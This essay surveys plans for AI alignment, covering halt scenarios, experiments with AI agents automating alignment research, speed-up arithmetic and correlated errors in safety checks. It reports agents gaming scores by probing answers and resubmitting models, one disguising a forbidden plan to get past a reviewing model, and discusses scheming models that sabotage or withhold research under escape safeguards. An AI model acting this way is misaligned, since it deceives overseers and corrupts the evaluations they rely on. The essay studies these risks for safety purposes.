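Kokotajlo is more hopeful. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him, he says that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, and that about a decade of slower, more open development might provide it. His group's scenario for an indefinite halt, called Plan S, is closer to what MIRI wants. The group is sympathetic to Plan S and thinks it might be better than Plan A, but expects it to collapse within a decade or so. It also expects less progress on alignment during a halt, because researchers would have no new models to study. That loss would be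 serious if the useful work is experimental, but small if it is mostly theory.

In Soares's example, an agreement to halt would have to last 25 years. Some agreements last that long, but others soon collapse. Alexander notes that the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

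Plan S assumes that AI research would continue in secret at no more than a tenth of its former speed. If superintelligence is five years away at full speed, a halt that never broke down would mean that it was at least fifty years away, which is twice the time that Soares's example needs. If the halt collapsed after ten years, developers would have made only one year's progress and would need four more at full speed:

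10 + 4 = 14 years, instead of 5

Fourteen years might be enough if Kokotajlo's estimate of a decade is right. Soares's imaginary project would still be 11 years short, and the gap would be wider if developers had stockpiled chips during the halt.

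## Can AI systems do the missing years of research?

If alignment needs more years of research than people have left, AI systems might do some of that research. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence directly, which he thinks may be extremely difficult. Their easier task is to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they trust to do it well. They could read and understand its work, because it would be in their own field. If people can work out how to align a superintelligence, this model could too.

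Leike's plan is much the same as the one OpenAI's Superalignment team had, but some parts of it now exist. During 2025, Claude took over almost all of his team's research coding and most of the reading of test transcripts. Leike expects the remaining parts to come from many small improvements to existing models.

The plan makes three assumptions:

- Such a system arrives, and people learn to trust it, before anyone builds one that could take over.
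- People can check its work.
- Enough alignment research produces results that someone can score, because developers improve AI systems mainly by training and comparing them on scores.

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives a reason to accept part of the first assumption. An AI system able to escape human control would probably also be able to do excellent alignment research, since it would eventually have to align its own successors. So the ability will probably exist in time, but people may fail to get honest, careful work from these systems. Carlsmith adds that the plan could succeed even if people could never align a superintelligence on their own, because the first automated researchers could help to build better ones. Even if the automated researchers also failed, their work might produce evidence that nobody should build superintelligence.

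### Experiments on problems with a score

Anthropic's researchers have tested how well AI agents do when a computer can score the results. In an experiment that the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem that resembles people supervising a superintelligence. A weak "teacher" model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger "student" model has to learn from those labels. The score compares three results on the same test:

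gap recovered = (student taught by the weak model − weak model) ÷ (student taught with correct answers − weak model)

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

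The methods worked less well elsewhere. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another failed on programming. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so some found the correct ones by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the programming problems, they skipped the weak teacher and ran the code to see whether it worked.

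Import AI observed that the only meaningful job left to people in this experiment was suggesting research directions. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents still needed that help. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to "jailbreaks" (requests worded to get round a model's safeguards). For each one, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

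1. An agent reads earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
2. A separate model checks the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trains a small, freely available model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five public tests, whose questions the agent never sees. It rejects the method if the model has become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

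The agents found methods that reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. In every case, the top method also improved the model's score on another test that the agents had not been told about. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips, while the researchers were paid $150.

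Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The people had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. If all 150 were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. Under the same assumptions, the best of four human ideas for each failure would be only about 2 points too high.

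Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were similar. For problems like these, people may no longer need to suggest a direction, but they still had to choose the failures and make sure that the tests measured them.

One smaller experiment is closer to Leike's plan, because a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. It needed only about 2,400 examples. However, Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to decide which data worked best, and the audit didn't cover other kinds of misbehaviour. Chen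 and colleagues also didn't test whether such gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### An experiment without a score

Agents did much worse when nobody gave them a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested a Claude Opus 4.8 agent on the questions behind two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike what it has seen before. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its running costs and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

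The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. But the agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computer set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Kirgis's team had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents lacked judgement about research. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the human authors, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their running budget unused. Their AI reviewer rejected every draft and found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats, although they needed to change the research.

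Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they had their own answers to the same questions. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same failures. The result could go out of date quickly, and they plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

### How much of alignment research can anyone score?

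Leike thinks much of alignment research can already be scored. Researchers can measure supervision methods by how much of the performance gap they recover, the behaviour of finished models by automated audits, and safeguards against a hostile model by simulated attacks. For other subjects, he suggests writing detailed marking criteria, letting agents optimise for them, and correcting the criteria whenever the agents find a way to cheat. Where judgement is hard to automate, agents could try far more ideas than a person would, keep the interesting results, and repeat the experiments many times to check that the results are real.

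Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement improved, as in the two Anthropic experiments. In "normal science", they have to judge whether an experiment was informative and what it means, but further experiments can correct them. In "conceptual research", neither experiments nor mathematical proofs can settle a dispute by the time people need the answer, so they can only think and argue about it. Some alignment research is conceptual, including work on what agency is and on whether a collection of evidence shows that a model is safe.

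He expects conceptual work to be the hardest to automate, for much the same reason that philosophy has less agreed progress than physics. He proposes automating experimental work first and using it to find better ways of checking conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities, who can't judge such work alone, can reach the right results with the system's help. A method that worked there might also help people judge arguments about alignment.

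Whether AI can do the missing research depends on what it takes to build a trustworthy AI researcher. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it mainly takes more experiments of the kind people already do. If it takes a new theory, as Soares would expect, people would have to do the conceptual work before they had a trustworthy AI to help with it.

### When only part of the work gets faster

Suppose that AI systems speed up most alignment research but leave some of it at human speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall effect. If a share p of the work goes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

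overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If 80% of the work goes ten times faster, the work as a whole goes 1 ÷ (0.20 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, the whole would go only five times faster, because the other 20% would take as long as before.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes ten times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
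|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

A speed-up of 3.6 would still be valuable. If alignment is 10% done, as Dearnaley guesses, a field growing by 20% a year would need about twelve and a half years to finish it. If all the field's work went 3.6 times faster from today, it would need about seven years, and at ten times faster, three and a half.

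Leike says that decisions requiring research taste take up very little of his team's time, which would put alignment near the bottom row of the table. The law also might not apply to his suggestion of trying many more ideas, because it assumes that people and machines keep doing the same mixture of work. But the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that a small amount of judgement can determine whether the rest of the work is worth anything.

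Actual speed-ups are hard to measure. In an informal poll around November 2025, managers of Anthropic's alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This implies that they thought the tools raised output by at least 11 to 33%. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* gives one person's much higher estimate, in which safety research goes three to five times faster, and later at least ten times faster, using AI systems that are still safe.

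### Faster than what?

AI systems that speed up alignment research will probably speed up capabilities research too. What matters is how much alignment work gets done before AI reaches a dangerous level:

alignment work done in time = years left at today's pace × (alignment speed-up ÷ capabilities speed-up)

Suppose dangerous systems are five years away at today's pace. If capabilities and alignment research both go ten times faster, those systems arrive in six months, and the alignment field has done the same five years' worth of work it would have done anyway. If capabilities research goes ten times faster but alignment research only 3.6 times, the field does 1.8 years' worth. The field gains only if alignment research speeds up more than capabilities research. If alignment research goes ten times faster and capabilities research five times, the systems arrive in one year, and the field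 has done ten years' worth of work by then.

Even when the two speed-ups are equal, anything that stays at human speed has less time. Governments would have six months instead of five years to respond to a warning, and theorists would have the same six months for serial research that AI couldn't speed up.

There are good reasons to expect capabilities research to speed up more than alignment research, because much of it aims to improve a measurable score. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that companies can ultimately check progress in capabilities by their revenue, and can try again after a failure. People may have only their own fallible judgement for checking whether a system is aligned. Chen and colleagues have a similar worry about their own approach. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each test took only half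 an hour of training, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

Carlsmith replies that companies face the same difficulty whenever they want AI to do work that is hard to judge, such as designing a product or planning a business. They have a strong financial reason to solve it, and alignment researchers could use the solution. He also notes that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. But companies might automate capabilities research first and turn to the harder subjects only when little time is left, so he still considers it extremely important to hold back capabilities.

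Companies can also change the ratio by choosing what their AI systems work on. The AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve a quarter of computing power for safety is meant to do this. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, argues that alignment research won't automatically speed up as models become more capable, because organisations must first build the capacity to use them for it. It rejects the forecast that most alignment work will happen during a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If the paper is right, a company that waits for a better model before preparing will lose much of the time the model was supposed to save.

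### Mistakes that nobody notices

An AI that does research honestly could still persuade people that a dangerous system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps people estimate whether the next one is secretly pursuing its own goals. The paper assumes that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work, but the estimate could still look convincing and be wrong.

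Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI agents' mistakes may be harder to find than those of human researchers. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make some mistakes that a person would not. An agent might, for example, name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested.

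Agents that share the same training are also likely to make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement less reassuring than it looks. Suppose that five checks each have a 20% chance of passing a misaligned model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five pass it is

0.2⁵ = 0.03%

But if half of each check's errors come from a blind spot they all share, the chance is about 10%, more than 300 times higher. Someone who assumed the checks were independent would be badly overconfident, even if they had each check's error rate right.

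A commenter on Leike's essay considers mistakes shared by copies of a model a more serious obstacle than whether AI can match people's research taste. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and much of that protection would disappear if copies of one model did most of the research. The commenter adds that checking only the difficult decisions wouldn't solve this, because even routine coding involves dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to report.

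In Anthropic's August study, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, checked the code and confirmed suspected cheating, so one blind spot could have affected all three tasks. Using models from several companies should reduce this risk, but perhaps not by much. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 failed in nearly the same ways, even though they come from rival developers.

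Carlsmith replies that people can examine how a system produces its work as well as the work itself. They could train a model on the easiest physics problems, see how well it does on slightly harder ones that they can still mark, and use the pattern to judge how far to trust it on problems they can't mark. He adds that the first automated researchers only have to match the best people, so checking them should be much easier than checking a superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this kind of generalisation is one of the two leading approaches, along with better methods of supervision. But they think both still have unsolved problems, and that people may not get the chance to correct a mistaken safety estimate.

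### What if the researcher is misaligned?

Carlsmith's suggestion of studying easier problems fails if the model is deliberately misleading the people who study it. Such a model could sabotage its own research or withhold good ideas. Withholding is hard to detect, because checking the model's work can expose flaws but can't easily show that the model could have done better.

The evidence so far is about cruder misconduct. Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 proposed methods and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In a few, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported as successes came from cheating, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and the 2.4% excludes anything the monitors missed. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant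 cheating of this kind, and their agents tended to give up promising claims when the results went against them.

Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems able to do this research may not be scheming, especially if they arrive soon and resemble today's models. Much of the work consists of limited tasks, which don't obviously require a system with long-term goals of its own. If the systems do scheme, people might detect the scheming and train it away, perhaps with help from weaker AI.

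The last resort would be to use a system that people suspect of scheming, but only for research they can check very thoroughly, and with strong safeguards against escape. Carlsmith finds this frightening and says people should first look for another plan, such as slowing down. He thinks that if they did try it, the main aim should be to learn enough to rule out scheming in the systems they use next.
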